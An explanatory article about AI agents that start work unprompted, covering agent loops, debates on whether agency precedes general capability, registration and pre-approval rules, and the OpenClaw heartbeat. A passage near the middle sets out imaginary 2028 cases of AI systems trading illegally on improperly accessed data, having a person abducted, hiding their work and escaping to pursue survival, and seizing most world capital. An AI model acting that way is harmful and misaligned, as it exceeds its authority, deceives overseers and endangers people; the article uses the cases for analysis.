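# AI systems that act without being prompted: whether they could come before general capability, and proposals to register and approve them first

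## What it means for an AI system to act without being prompted

A prompt is an instruction or message that causes an AI system to begin work. A system acts without being prompted when it starts an activity that no person requested at that moment. A chatbot only responds to messages, but an agent with access to someone's email might open the inbox while its user is asleep, find a supplier's unanswered question about an order, and reply.

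Commercial products already come close to the night-time scene. On 21 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app which its *Release notes* (2026) describe as a "proactive agent". Duet watches a user's connected apps, sends a briefing every morning and keeps working on a cloud computer after the user closes the app, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. It asks permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. So Duet would read the supplier's email unprompted but ask before sending a reply. Lowyat.NET's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet Personal Agent To Rival OpenAI Dots, Meta Muse* groups it with two slightly earlier products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

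A year earlier, such behaviour was still mostly an ambition. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research* covered an OpenAI feature that does most of its research at night and has the results ready for the user. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, conceded that "most agents still need to be told what to do."

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a repeating cycle. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes recent agents as large general-purpose models with scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use. An agent, then, is an AI system that repeatedly takes actions with tools to pursue a goal.

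In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how the cycle runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user types a request to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

1. The scaffold assembles a long text that contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent has permission to do, and the user's request.
2. It sends this text to the model, and the model produces a response. The response is either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that displays a file.
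3. If the model has requested a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing to the model again.
4. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user. Control then returns to the user.

The scaffold keeps the memory, and the model does nothing between calls. Codex sends the conversation so far with every call. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter substitute.

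In Bolin's account, a person starts every turn, but a timer, a new email or an alert from another program can also start the loop by supplying the opening text. An agent can therefore start work at two in the morning even though its model only responds to input.

### Three properties that share one vocabulary

Writers on AI use "autonomous", "agentic" and "proactive" for at least three different things. The first is self-initiation, in which a system starts an activity without a person requesting it at that moment. The second is an unrequested action, in which a system working on a task someone gave it takes a step that nobody asked for or authorised. The third is the pursuit of a self-chosen goal, which the system generated itself rather than received from a developer or user.

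Researchers define acting without being prompted in different ways. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that research on voice assistants and robots uses "proactivity" both for starting a conversation and for taking any initiative during one. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) extends the word to agents that plan and act in a loop. It describes their proactivity as commitment to "internally maintained goals", but does not specify who set those goals. Older definitions also vary. Among the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser's from 1997 has the agent acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge's from 1999 has agents acting "to meet their design objectives". Treating these definitions as interchangeable confuses machines that serve a purpose with machines that have a purpose of their own.

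Self-initiation is the property that Duet's morning briefing illustrates. It comes in a weak and a strong form, and Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, draw the line between them for programming agents. A reactive agent runs only when the developer starts it. A scheduled agent runs at set times or when a predefined event occurs. A situation-aware agent monitors events continuously and works out for itself whether any of them warrants action. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, write the situation-aware agent's decision as

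$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[U(o;\theta)] - \mathrm{Cost}(s,a;\theta)$$

Here *a* is one of four actions (notify the developer, ask a question, draft something, or stay silent), *o* is the action's outcome, *U* is how useful that outcome is to the developer, *s* is what the developer is doing at the time, and *θ* is what the agent has learned about this developer. The agent interrupts only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption, and otherwise it stays silent.

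Bui and Evangelopoulos compared five programming agents already in use and rated one reactive and four scheduled. They found no public document showing that any of the five calculated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated staying silent as an option. They relied on public documentation from before May 2026, which predates Duet and Muse and cannot rule out undocumented features.

Ferreira (2026) sets a stricter standard in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments. He considers an agent still reactive if a schedule or an event triggers it. He focuses on the judgement that comes before any task, which he calls the activation problem. His example is a personal agent that receives three signals almost at once: an urgent warning from a system at the user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at the children's school, and a sensor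 reading that shows the user has been sitting still for too long. The agent should put the warning first unless the family messages report an injured child, and it cannot determine that order by considering each signal separately.

Being good at the work does not give an agent this judgement. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tested 23 combinations of model and scaffold on simulated users over several days. They warn that even correct work can rest on a misreading of what the user needs, take the user time to review, or undermine trust. For most purposes, though, the broad sense of self-initiation is the useful one, because a supplier receives an agent's email whether a clock or a calculation started the agent.

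Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a mild hypothetical example of unrequested steps within a task. A user asks an agent to find and buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. The agent checks local listings, reads reviews, considers the user's past preferences and buys the ticket. The user spelled out none of the intermediate steps, but any reasonable person would say that the request covered them. If the film has sold out and the agent buys a ticket from a reseller at three times the price, however, that is an unrequested action in the full sense, because it serves the user's goal by a means the user never authorised.

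The boundary between the two versions is not sharp, and developers cannot make it sharp by forbidding every step the user did not list. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the route. People give tasks to agents because agents can work out the steps themselves, and the same ability causes the trouble.

Self-chosen goals are harder to illustrate with existing machines. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents. For example, a passenger gives the destination, and an engineer gives the programming task. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover, which does astonishing things by itself but does not decide whether to explore.

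The closest example in their paper to a machine with goals of its own is the self-driving laboratory, a robotic platform with an AI system that forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. The system chooses its next target, but the people who built it decided that it would do research and in which field. Likewise, AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found moves that no human had taught it, but people chose the games. Ferreira classes self-play systems as "autonomous", but his test is whether anyone holds revocable authority over what the system does on their behalf, and he says explicitly that the origin of the goal does not determine whether a system is autonomous.

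Each of the three properties can occur without the others. An agent that compiles a briefing at seven every morning starts by itself, but it pursues a goal its user gave it and may stay within its permissions. The ticket-buying agent starts on request and keeps to the user's goal, but still does something unauthorised. A system can choose its own goal even when prompted, if somebody tells it to pick a project and carry it out. That person has started the activity and authorised the choice, and the system decides only what the goal is. The properties can also occur together. The agent that writes to the supplier at night starts unprompted and, unless its user has allowed it to send mail, exceeds its permissions, though its goal of keeping up with the correspondence is still the user's.

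Autonomy, the degree to which a system operates without human direction or approval, is distinct from self-initiation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition". They borrow a five-level scale on which the user's role goes from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On the project's website, they place chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. A highly autonomous programming agent may work all night without supervision, but on a task that someone typed in. A reminder service that sends a reminder unprompted and then waits for orders has almost no autonomy, even though it starts by itself.

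### How little intelligence an agent needs

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, decline to give one definition of an agent. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and using internal resources to achieve them.
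3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when an outcome differs from what was expected, and revising expectations to match.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six capacities more or less without outside control.

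A sponge larva ranks low on this scheme. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A more advanced robot vacuum cleaner maps a room by wandering at random, starts itself from time to time to check the floor for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both have some claim to being agents, since their behaviour is organised around a task, unlike the drifting of a grain of sand.

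The vacuum cleaner is the more informative example of the two because it starts checking the floor without being asked. It does this with no understanding of anything except floors, and it does not determine whether floors should be clean.

Not everyone would call a vacuum cleaner that starts by itself an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define an agent as a system that things can be "up to", and whose actions reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They concluded in 2024 that the best language models of the day did not meet this definition. Staufer and colleagues, who needed a definition to decide which products to survey, require an agent to adapt to new tasks, and the vacuum cleaner would fail that requirement. The disagreement is largely about the word "agent", since all sides can accept that the machine starts by itself and is not clever.

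The larva and the vacuum cleaner do not prove the stronger view that agency is independent of intelligence. In Chai and Railton's own account, animals became intelligent by acting and learning from the results, so intelligence and the agency needed to sustain it evolved together.

### General capability and the lack of a measure for it

General capability is competence across most of the cognitive tasks people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality and autonomy as separate dimensions of an AI system. The program AlphaGo, for example, chose its own moves but could do nothing except play Go.

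Researchers have good measures of narrow competence. For example, they can score a program that reads handwritten digits by counting how many it gets right. Chai and Railton give several reasons why this does not extend to generalist agents. In an open environment, tests are scarcer and people dispute what they should reward. Agents that behave well when tested alone may also produce new effects when they interact. A generalist also needs several scores, for how quickly it learns a new task, how well it then performs and how it copes with uncertainty that compounds over many steps. There is no settled way to combine these scores. If one system is better at contract law and another at planning a kitchen, which is more general depends on how someone chooses to weight the two skills.

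A minimum standard avoids the problem of defining general capability only by setting a lower bar. Staufer and colleagues required every agent in their index to be general enough to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks. Thirty products qualified by the end of 2025, but few people would say that all thirty could do most of what a human mind can do. Any claim about whether self-initiation came before general capability therefore depends on first agreeing on a test for general capability. Self-initiation is easier to date because a product either starts work unasked or does not.

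### Notification, registration and pre-approval

Governments can regulate self-starting systems with three kinds of rule, which differ in how much they let an authority do. Notification means telling an authority that a system exists or is planned, without having to wait for consent. Registration means entering a developer, a model or an individual agent in an official record, sometimes as a condition of operating. Pre-approval means getting an authority's consent before training or release begins.

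Under a notification rule, the company behind the night-time email agent files a form and can release the product the same day, whatever the authority thinks. Under a registration rule, the agent or its maker appears in a record, which the puzzled supplier might use to find out who is responsible. Under pre-approval, the company must keep the agent switched off until the authority approves it. To persuade the authority, the company might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

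Registration covers the widest range of arrangements of the three. It is little more than notification if the office must accept every complete form, but the office has most of the power of a licensing body if it can refuse or remove an entry and so make operation unlawful. A law's name is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is.

Any of these rules also needs a criterion for when it applies. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, so that the rule covers systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or they can look at what the system does and how much freedom it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour considering degrees of autonomy, because a framework that ignores them would hold very different agents to the same standards, which would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

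Two questions affect which of these rules, if any, makes sense. The first is whether systems that start activity themselves, or choose their own goals, are easier to build than generally competent systems. If they are, rules that wait for general capability will take effect late. The second is whether developers can predict what such systems will do. A notification rule can operate without an answer, since it only requires disclosure that a system exists, but pre-approval needs one because the authority relies on somebody's forecast of how the system will behave.

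## The argument that agency is easier to build than general competence

A robot vacuum cleaner can start work by itself, while a language model that can explain contract law and write working software does nothing until it receives text. This contrast suggests that the ability to start an activity is separate from general competence and easier to build. If so, systems that act without being prompted could be common before anyone builds a generally capable one.

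Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence and agency are separable, so a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.
2. Intelligence is the harder of the two to build.
3. Today's models wait for requests because developers designed them to wait, and developers can change the design without making a model any more capable.
4. Somebody will want to change it before anybody has built a generally capable system.

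The conclusion is that self-starting systems will arrive before generally capable ones.

"Agency" has a loose meaning in these premises. It includes both starting an activity and carrying it through to a useful result, and several of the disputes below depend on which part a writer means.

### Whether intelligence and agency come apart

A language model can supply problem-solving ability to whoever directs it, much as a forklift lets a driver of ordinary strength lift more than a champion weightlifter. The driver still decides what to lift. Developers spend most of the computation on training the model to predict how a text continues. Any problem that someone can pose and answer in writing can take this form, so a model that predicts well enough becomes a general problem-solver without acquiring an aim. A person or another program can then direct it. In a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4,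 a model that OpenAI released in 2023, perhaps 99.9% of the computation would have gone into the predictor. Turning the predictor into an agent would have taken some extra training, a set of instructions and a scaffold.

A practical reason for this imbalance is that a model learning from stored text can make trillions of small adjustments in quick succession, whereas a system that learns by acting has to wait for the result of each action before it can adjust.

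McCluskey's *Agenty AGI* (2022) quotes a blunter version from ESRogs, a commenter on the forum LessWrong: "The smart part is not the agent-y part." On this view, intelligence is the hard part, and adding agency is more like writing a good prompt. McCluskey thinks this is mostly correct, at least under the definition of agency he takes from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which software is more of an agent when its goals cover more subjects and reach further into the future.

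A user can type a goal of that kind, such as "increase the company's profits over the next ten years", as easily as "summarise this report". But typing it does not give the system the ability to run a company. An agent needs at least a goal, information about its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting. A user can write the goal, and a programmer can provide the means by connecting an email account. Working out which information matters and making a plan that still works when circumstances change are much of what people mean by intelligence. So the first two premises are strong for goals, triggers and tools, and much weaker for planning.

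"Separable" also has two meanings. Agency and intelligence are logically separable, since a system could in principle have either without the other. Whether they are separable in the systems people actually build depends on how those systems are trained. Training a model only to predict text mostly produces intelligence. Training it to accomplish many difficult tasks produces both, because it has to learn to act to succeed and to understand its surroundings to act well.

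This second kind of training has become more important since GPT-4, because models trained to reason at length rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for success. The 99.9% estimate therefore describes an older way of training, and developers who use the newer one to build competence may also get a good deal of agency.

Chai and Railton draw a related objection from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its developers argued that it got better at chess and Go as they removed human input. It became competent by acting freely and learning from the results, so it makes little sense to ask whether freedom to act or competence came first. The example is limited because a board game gives a clear result after every match, which running a business does not. Still, it shows that a capable machine doesn't have to be built like the forklift.

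### Why current models wait

In *Against Coercion*, a philosophical paper on AI and human control, Sekatskaya (2026) includes the ability to initiate action among five criteria for a genuine digital agent. She says most publicly available language models conspicuously lack this ability because engineers built them as passive systems that receive a request and return a response. She sees no reason in principle why a machine could not initiate action, and she thinks the limitation is already disappearing as companies connect models to programs that run continuously and monitor financial markets, military networks or infrastructure.

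The design of the agent loop supports her argument, since developers don't have to retrain a model to have a timer start the loop instead of a person.

A more systematic case for treating autonomy as a choice comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which introduced the five-level scale running from the user as operator to the user as observer. They hold constant a model, its tools, the computer it works on and the user's request, which is for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. Then they vary the design:

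- With the user as operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand.
- With the user as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- With the user as consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research over a longer period, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge along the way.

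The agent becomes more independent at each step, although its abilities stay the same. Feng and colleagues also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and processes large numbers of calculations without supervision. They say this agent has low agency because it can do so little, and high autonomy because nobody needs to be involved.

The research example supports less of the argument than it appears to, because a person asks for the research at every level. The levels differ only in how closely the user supervises the agent afterwards. The calculator is a more useful example because it runs continuously on its own. It can do so safely only because its job is simple and well defined, and Feng and colleagues make the same point about weaker agents in general. Developers can give any agent any degree of independence, but its competence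 limits how much is worth giving.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gave the rival explanation in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He wrote that general AI systems had so far been tools that mostly did not act on their own. He attributed this partly to design, but largely to the systems not being good enough at the relevant skills for people to trust them with complex actions. Their autonomy, in which he included flexible long-range planning, lagged behind their other abilities, he wrote.

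Sekatskaya and Aguirre can both be right, since a feature may be easy to add but not worth adding. The timing of commercial products fits Aguirre's explanation somewhat better. Timers are ordinary software, and OpenAI could have attached one to GPT-4 in 2023. But it didn't introduce ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight, until 2025, and Anthropic opened its preview of Claude Duet in October 2026. By then models could do enough unprompted work to justify interrupting the user. Duet must still ask before it sends a message or makes a payment, which is the kind of design restriction that Feng and colleagues describe.

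### The precedent in evolution

Animals acted long before any of them reasoned well. Sekatskaya attributes this to their need to find food and avoid predators before they could think complicated thoughts. Every animal that can plan can also start a course of action by itself. In language models the two abilities are separate, so a model can produce a deep analysis and remain passive. She concludes that evolution linked reasoning and initiating action by accident, and that the concepts don't require the link.

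This is good evidence that one ability can exist without the other, but it does not settle which comes first. Among animals, simple agents came first, because an animal that reasoned brilliantly but never moved would starve. In Sekatskaya's account of language models the order is reversed, because developers trained them on an enormous body of human writing and produced sophisticated reasoners that do not initiate anything. AI developers do not face the pressure that animals did, since a company can keep a passive reasoner running for as long as customers pay for its answers.

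Chai and Railton add that the early agents were limited to fixed behaviours. These need little cognition and work well in circumstances that keep recurring, but they leave an animal less able to adapt its goals and actions when circumstances change. More flexible agency developed together with the intelligence needed to sustain it. Evolution is therefore a precedent for agents that act unprompted with little intelligence in a narrow setting, as the vacuum cleaner does, but not for agents that pursue wide-ranging plans without much intelligence.

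### Whether what is easy to build arrives early

McCluskey accepts that agency is easier to build than general competence but predicts that general competence will come first. Under mildly optimistic assumptions about how responsibly the leading developers behave, he expects human-level AI services (Drexler's term for systems designed to produce a specific output) to arrive anywhere from months to a decade before human-level systems become broadly agent-like. These views are consistent because developers can easily leave agency out, even if it is easy to add. The argument that agency will come first therefore depends on its fourth premise, that somebody will want to add it early.

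McCluskey tests that premise by imagining that he runs a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, he can make the company do only what he wants, but this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to leave many decisions to the staff and give them a general sense of how to balance taste against health. To expand further, he stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding them for long-term profit and hardly checking how they pursue it. Supervision takes time, so people who want more work done will be tempted to supervise less. He takes the analogy as weak evidence that they will postpone the riskiest delegation until the systems are already better than people.

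Chess followed a similar course. For about a decade, a person and a chess program were a strong combination. There was no reason to remove the person until the program had become very good, at which point human error made the person mostly a liability.

High-frequency trading is an exception because people are too slow to approve each trade, regardless of how good the software is. McCluskey points out that even here developers can finish the learning and settle the strategy with people involved, then deploy a program that only reacts to patterns in numbers. No one approves each trade, but the program's goals remain narrow.

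The trading program also shows why his forecast does not refute the argument. He predicts when systems will have broad, long-range goals, but a system can start work by itself without such goals. A program that starts at seven, reads the news and produces a briefing is still a service in Drexler's sense. Self-starting services could therefore arrive early even if systems with broad, long-range goals arrive late.

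### Why long tasks need competence

Starting a task is a single step, but finishing it may take dozens, and mistakes accumulate. Aguirre gives a simple calculation. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 54% chance of completing a 20-step task. At 90% per step, the chance falls to about 12%. Over 100 steps, an agent that is right 97% of the time has only about a 5% chance of success, and it would need to be right about 99.3% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. Real tasks do not follow this formula exactly, because a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, while a bad one builds on them. Either way, an agent must be very competent before anyone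 can leave it alone with a long task.

Chai and Railton make the same point with a household robot that keeps the kitchen stocked. The robot has to learn what its owner eats, inspect the refrigerator without knocking anything over, read the dates on packages, find a seller and put the food away when it arrives. They judge that this takes more complex reasoning and planning than a language model needs to answer a person's questions. The robot may well begin its weekly inspection unprompted, but that is the easiest part to build.

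Aguirre's estimates in the same essay partly support the argument, however. He estimated how AI systems would reach human level in various abilities. For agency, which he defined as taking actions in pursuit of goals based on planning and prediction, he gave a 90% chance that this would come from combining existing models with known techniques, and a 5% chance that it would need new ones. He noted that ordinary software wrapped around a language model can make it an agent. For self-direction, in which a system develops and pursues its own goals, he gave a 40% chance to enlarging existing systems, 45% to adding known techniques and 15% to new techniques. These are one person's judgements, based mainly on the models of mid-2024. They suggest that Aguirre regarded the lag in autonomy as temporary and expected engineering to remove most of it.

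### Where the goals would come from

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, raise a further objection, which concerns whether a machine would want to do things rather than how well it could do them. A machine can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning, but it can acquire a new desire only by deriving it from an existing desire or through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. To act across many contexts, a machine needs what they call productive desires, which can direct behaviour in more than one context. They argue that a machine cannot derive these from desires that can direct behaviour in only one context.

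Jebari and Lundborg use AlphaZero as an example. It might derive the aim of controlling the centre of the board from its aim of winning a board game, but both aims concern only the game. They conclude that AlphaZero will not become a general agent through self-improvement, however well it plays.

More computing power would help a program win, so a goal of winning could lead it to seek computers, but only if it represents the world outside the board. AlphaZero represents only positions and moves, whereas a language model's training text describes computers, money and companies. The objection is therefore stronger against game-playing programs than against the language models that developers now use as the basis for agents.

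Jebari and Lundborg also allow that people could create a general agent deliberately. Their paper opposes the idea that a narrow system might spontaneously acquire general agency. This objection applies to machines choosing their own goals, which the argument for early self-starting systems does not require, because a programmer can write a broad goal into the scaffold and set a timer.

Aguirre calls the claim that AI cannot have its own goals "absolute nonsense" and says it is easy to produce examples of systems with goals that nobody gave them. In his view, popular models show little of this because developers train it out, and developers could just as easily train it in. If so, developers partly decide whether a system chooses its own goals.

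Public discussion tends to treat all of this as one issue. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine that wants something much more than one that merely knows a lot. It quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said at Davos in January 2026 that AI agents had shown they "can acquire the will to survive". Critics regard such talk of machine motives as anthropomorphic. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls general AI an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. Malone's summary of the article for the Georgia Institute of Technology adds that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

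A program can run at night without having a will to survive. A vacuum cleaner needs no will to start cleaning, and an agent needs none to email a supplier. The charge of anthropomorphism is therefore fair against anyone who infers a will to survive from the fact that a program runs at night, but not against someone who only claims that it runs. An agent also doesn't have to survive unaided to have physical effects, since the supplier may load a lorry because of the email.

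A different kind of sceptic agrees that autonomous systems are dangerous but denies that autonomy emerges from them. On this view, autonomy follows from instructions and carelessness. Four imaginary systems, all set in 2028, illustrate it:

- A financial firm gives a model money to trade with and, through poor security, access to the firm's confidential data. The model makes a moderate profit from trades that would otherwise be illegal, and nobody notices.
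- A terrorist group or something like it asks an agent to plan how to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner, and to present the plan before acting. The agent comes up with the idea of kidnapping an official and, to test whether this is feasible, has a stranger abducted. The group rejects the plan and shuts the agent down, unaware that the victim is still locked in a room.
- Testers at an AI laboratory ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It hides what it is doing, and a copy escapes days later and begins to plan for its own survival.
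- A group of enthusiasts instructs a system to become self-aware and choose its own goals. It begins by making money and improving its own reliability, and ends up controlling almost all the capital in the world.

None of these systems develops a motive without human instruction. In the first two, people assign a task and the system takes steps that those people neither intended nor authorised. In the third, the testers ask for an autonomous system and get one that goes far beyond what they meant. The fourth system chooses its own goals, but only because its builders told it to.

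If this view is correct, it removes one obstacle to the argument, because autonomous systems would require only an instruction and some inattention, not a scientific breakthrough. But the scenarios also depend on considerable competence, and each would end quickly if the system were bad at its work. The trading model succeeds after three earlier projects have failed. The kidnapping agent deceives a stranger with forged emails and hires a cab company, and the last system manages a wave of corporate takeovers.

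### The predicted order and the record of 2025 and 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which helps to check whether the ability to act for long periods lagged behind broad ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the latest trend in this series is uncertain.

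The research group Epoch AI measures broad ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

The state of AI in 2023 supports Aguirre. GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject, but it could not reliably finish a task that took a skilled person five minutes. Sustained action came later. By GPT-5 the time horizon had grown fifty to sixty times, which closed much of the gap he described. The growth rates of the two abilities cannot be compared, because one is measured in minutes and the other in points whose size Epoch chose.

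Both sped up at about the same time. METR's horizon doubled roughly every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Epoch found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This would be expected if the same advances in training improved both, as Chai and Railton's account implies. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers could have built long-running agents whenever they chose.

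But a person assigns every task in METR's tests, so the time horizon is not evidence of whether a system can act unprompted. The release dates of products such as Pulse and Duet are the relevant evidence, and whether these products came before general capability depends on how general capability is judged. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a commentary in *Nature* which argues that language models already have general intelligence if they are judged by the standard applied to people and not expected to be perfect. Salvaggio is sceptical. If the commentary is right, general capability arrived first and the predicted order was wrong for agents built on language models.

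By a stricter standard, self-starting products did come first, though they were built on models that were already very broad. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, and in March 2025 he knew of no example. Pulse went on sale later that year, before anyone had a good case that a model met his standard.

### Existing sooner and mattering sooner

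The argument is easiest to defend if it claims only that self-initiating systems already exist. Timers and thermostats have been self-initiating in the broad sense for decades, and developers can make any language model so with a few lines of ordinary code. But the existence of such systems is little evidence of their importance. Governments don't need to register a motion-sensitive light switch, for example, even though it responds to events without anyone's request.

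A self-starting system matters when its actions have consequences, which depends on what it can access as well as how capable it is. The agent that answers a supplier at night needs only about three steps: read the message, write a reply and send it. At 97% reliability per step, it would get all three right about 91% of the time. That is reliable enough for a user to leave it switched on, but roughly one reply in eleven would still go wrong, perhaps by confirming an unwanted order. Systems that do short tasks with access to money, messages or files can therefore matter well before general capability. The competence objection still applies in full to running a company for a year without instructions, so that kind of agency would have to wait for general capability.

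Unrequested actions occur after a person has assigned a task, so the premises about waiting and timers do not apply to them. They require an agent with some freedom to choose its own means, and an agent can have that freedom within a single narrow field. A weak agent may delete the wrong folder while tidying a disk, and a stronger one may find an effective method that its user would have forbidden. So unrequested actions also exist before general capability, but the more serious kind becomes possible only as competence grows.

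The argument is weakest for self-chosen goals. A system can already pick a project if someone tells it to, and in that limited sense choosing a goal is as easy as writing a prompt. Jebari and Lundborg disagree with Aguirre about whether a system would form lasting goals that nobody asked for and pursue them across contexts. Knowing how easy it is to add a timer, or the order of events in evolution, doesn't help settle this. Experiments that leave agents running without a task test it more directly.

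## OpenClaw: an agent that wakes itself on a timer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model to the user's email, calendar and chat apps, and starts the model about every half hour, even if no one has written to it. This requires no change to the model, so OpenClaw supports the claim that self-initiation is easy to add.

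Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project that connected Anthropic's model Claude to WhatsApp. About eight weeks later, the article *Humans Welcome to Observe* reported that the project had changed its name twice and collected more than 125,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### How the heartbeat works

The developers call the regular wake-up a "heartbeat". According to the documentation of OpenClaw, it works as follows:

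1. A timer fires. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for people who connect to Claude with certain Anthropic login credentials. Users can change the interval or turn the heartbeat off.
2. Ordinary software checks whether to run the model at all. It skips the heartbeat outside any active hours the user has set, when other work is in progress, or when the file of standing instructions exists but is empty. The developers and the user set these rules, and the model plays no part in them.
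3. OpenClaw sends the model a fixed text in the place where a user's message would normally go. By default, this is an instruction to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, to follow it strictly, and not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier conversations. The developers wrote this text, and users can replace it with their own.
4. The model reads the file. A sample in the documentation has three items: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. Normally the user writes this file, so the goals are the user's.
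5. The model judges whether anything needs attention. The sample file does not define "urgent", so the model has to supply the standard.
6. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a code word. OpenClaw discards the reply, and by default the user sees nothing. Otherwise the model can write an alert or use its tools. Unless the user has set a different limit, the turn ends within ten minutes, and the model then does nothing until something starts it again.

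In this arrangement, the model judges when the goals people have given it apply. Bui and Evangelopoulos would call OpenClaw a scheduled agent because a clock starts it. But it has a documented way to stay silent, which they could not find in any of the five programming agents they compared.

The documentation describes two cases in which the model has more control over what it does. If the user deletes the instruction file instead of emptying it, the heartbeat still runs and "the model decides what to do." A model that follows the default text may still find little to do, because that text also rules out reviving old tasks. The agent can also edit the file. A user can ask it to add a daily calendar check, for example, or include a standing instruction to rewrite the list whenever it becomes stale. Some of the goals the agent reads at each heartbeat may then be ones it wrote itself, under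 a general permission the user gave once.

### What it costs to leave the agent switched on

Companies that sell access to models charge for the text a model reads and writes. They count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each heartbeat uses 5,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These four figures are assumptions, and the prices are not those of any particular model. At the default interval there are 48 heartbeats a day, so the daily cost is

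$$48 \times \frac{5{,}000 \times 2 + 300 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.624 \text{ dollars}$$

That is about 62 cents a day, or $19 a month. A model five times as expensive would cost $3.12 a day.

The cost estimate depends most on the assumed number of input tokens. OpenClaw's documentation gives about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens for a heartbeat without conversation history, but a user has to choose that setting. By default, the heartbeat runs inside the agent's main conversation and sends the whole history each time, which the documentation puts at about 100,000 tokens. The table applies the same assumed prices and 300 output tokens to several settings.

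| Setting | Heartbeats a day | Input tokens each | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, no history | 48 | 5,000 | $0.62 |
| Every hour, no history | 24 | 5,000 | $0.31 |
| Every 30 minutes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., no history | 26 | 5,000 | $0.34 |
| Every 30 minutes, full history | 48 | 100,000 | $9.74 |

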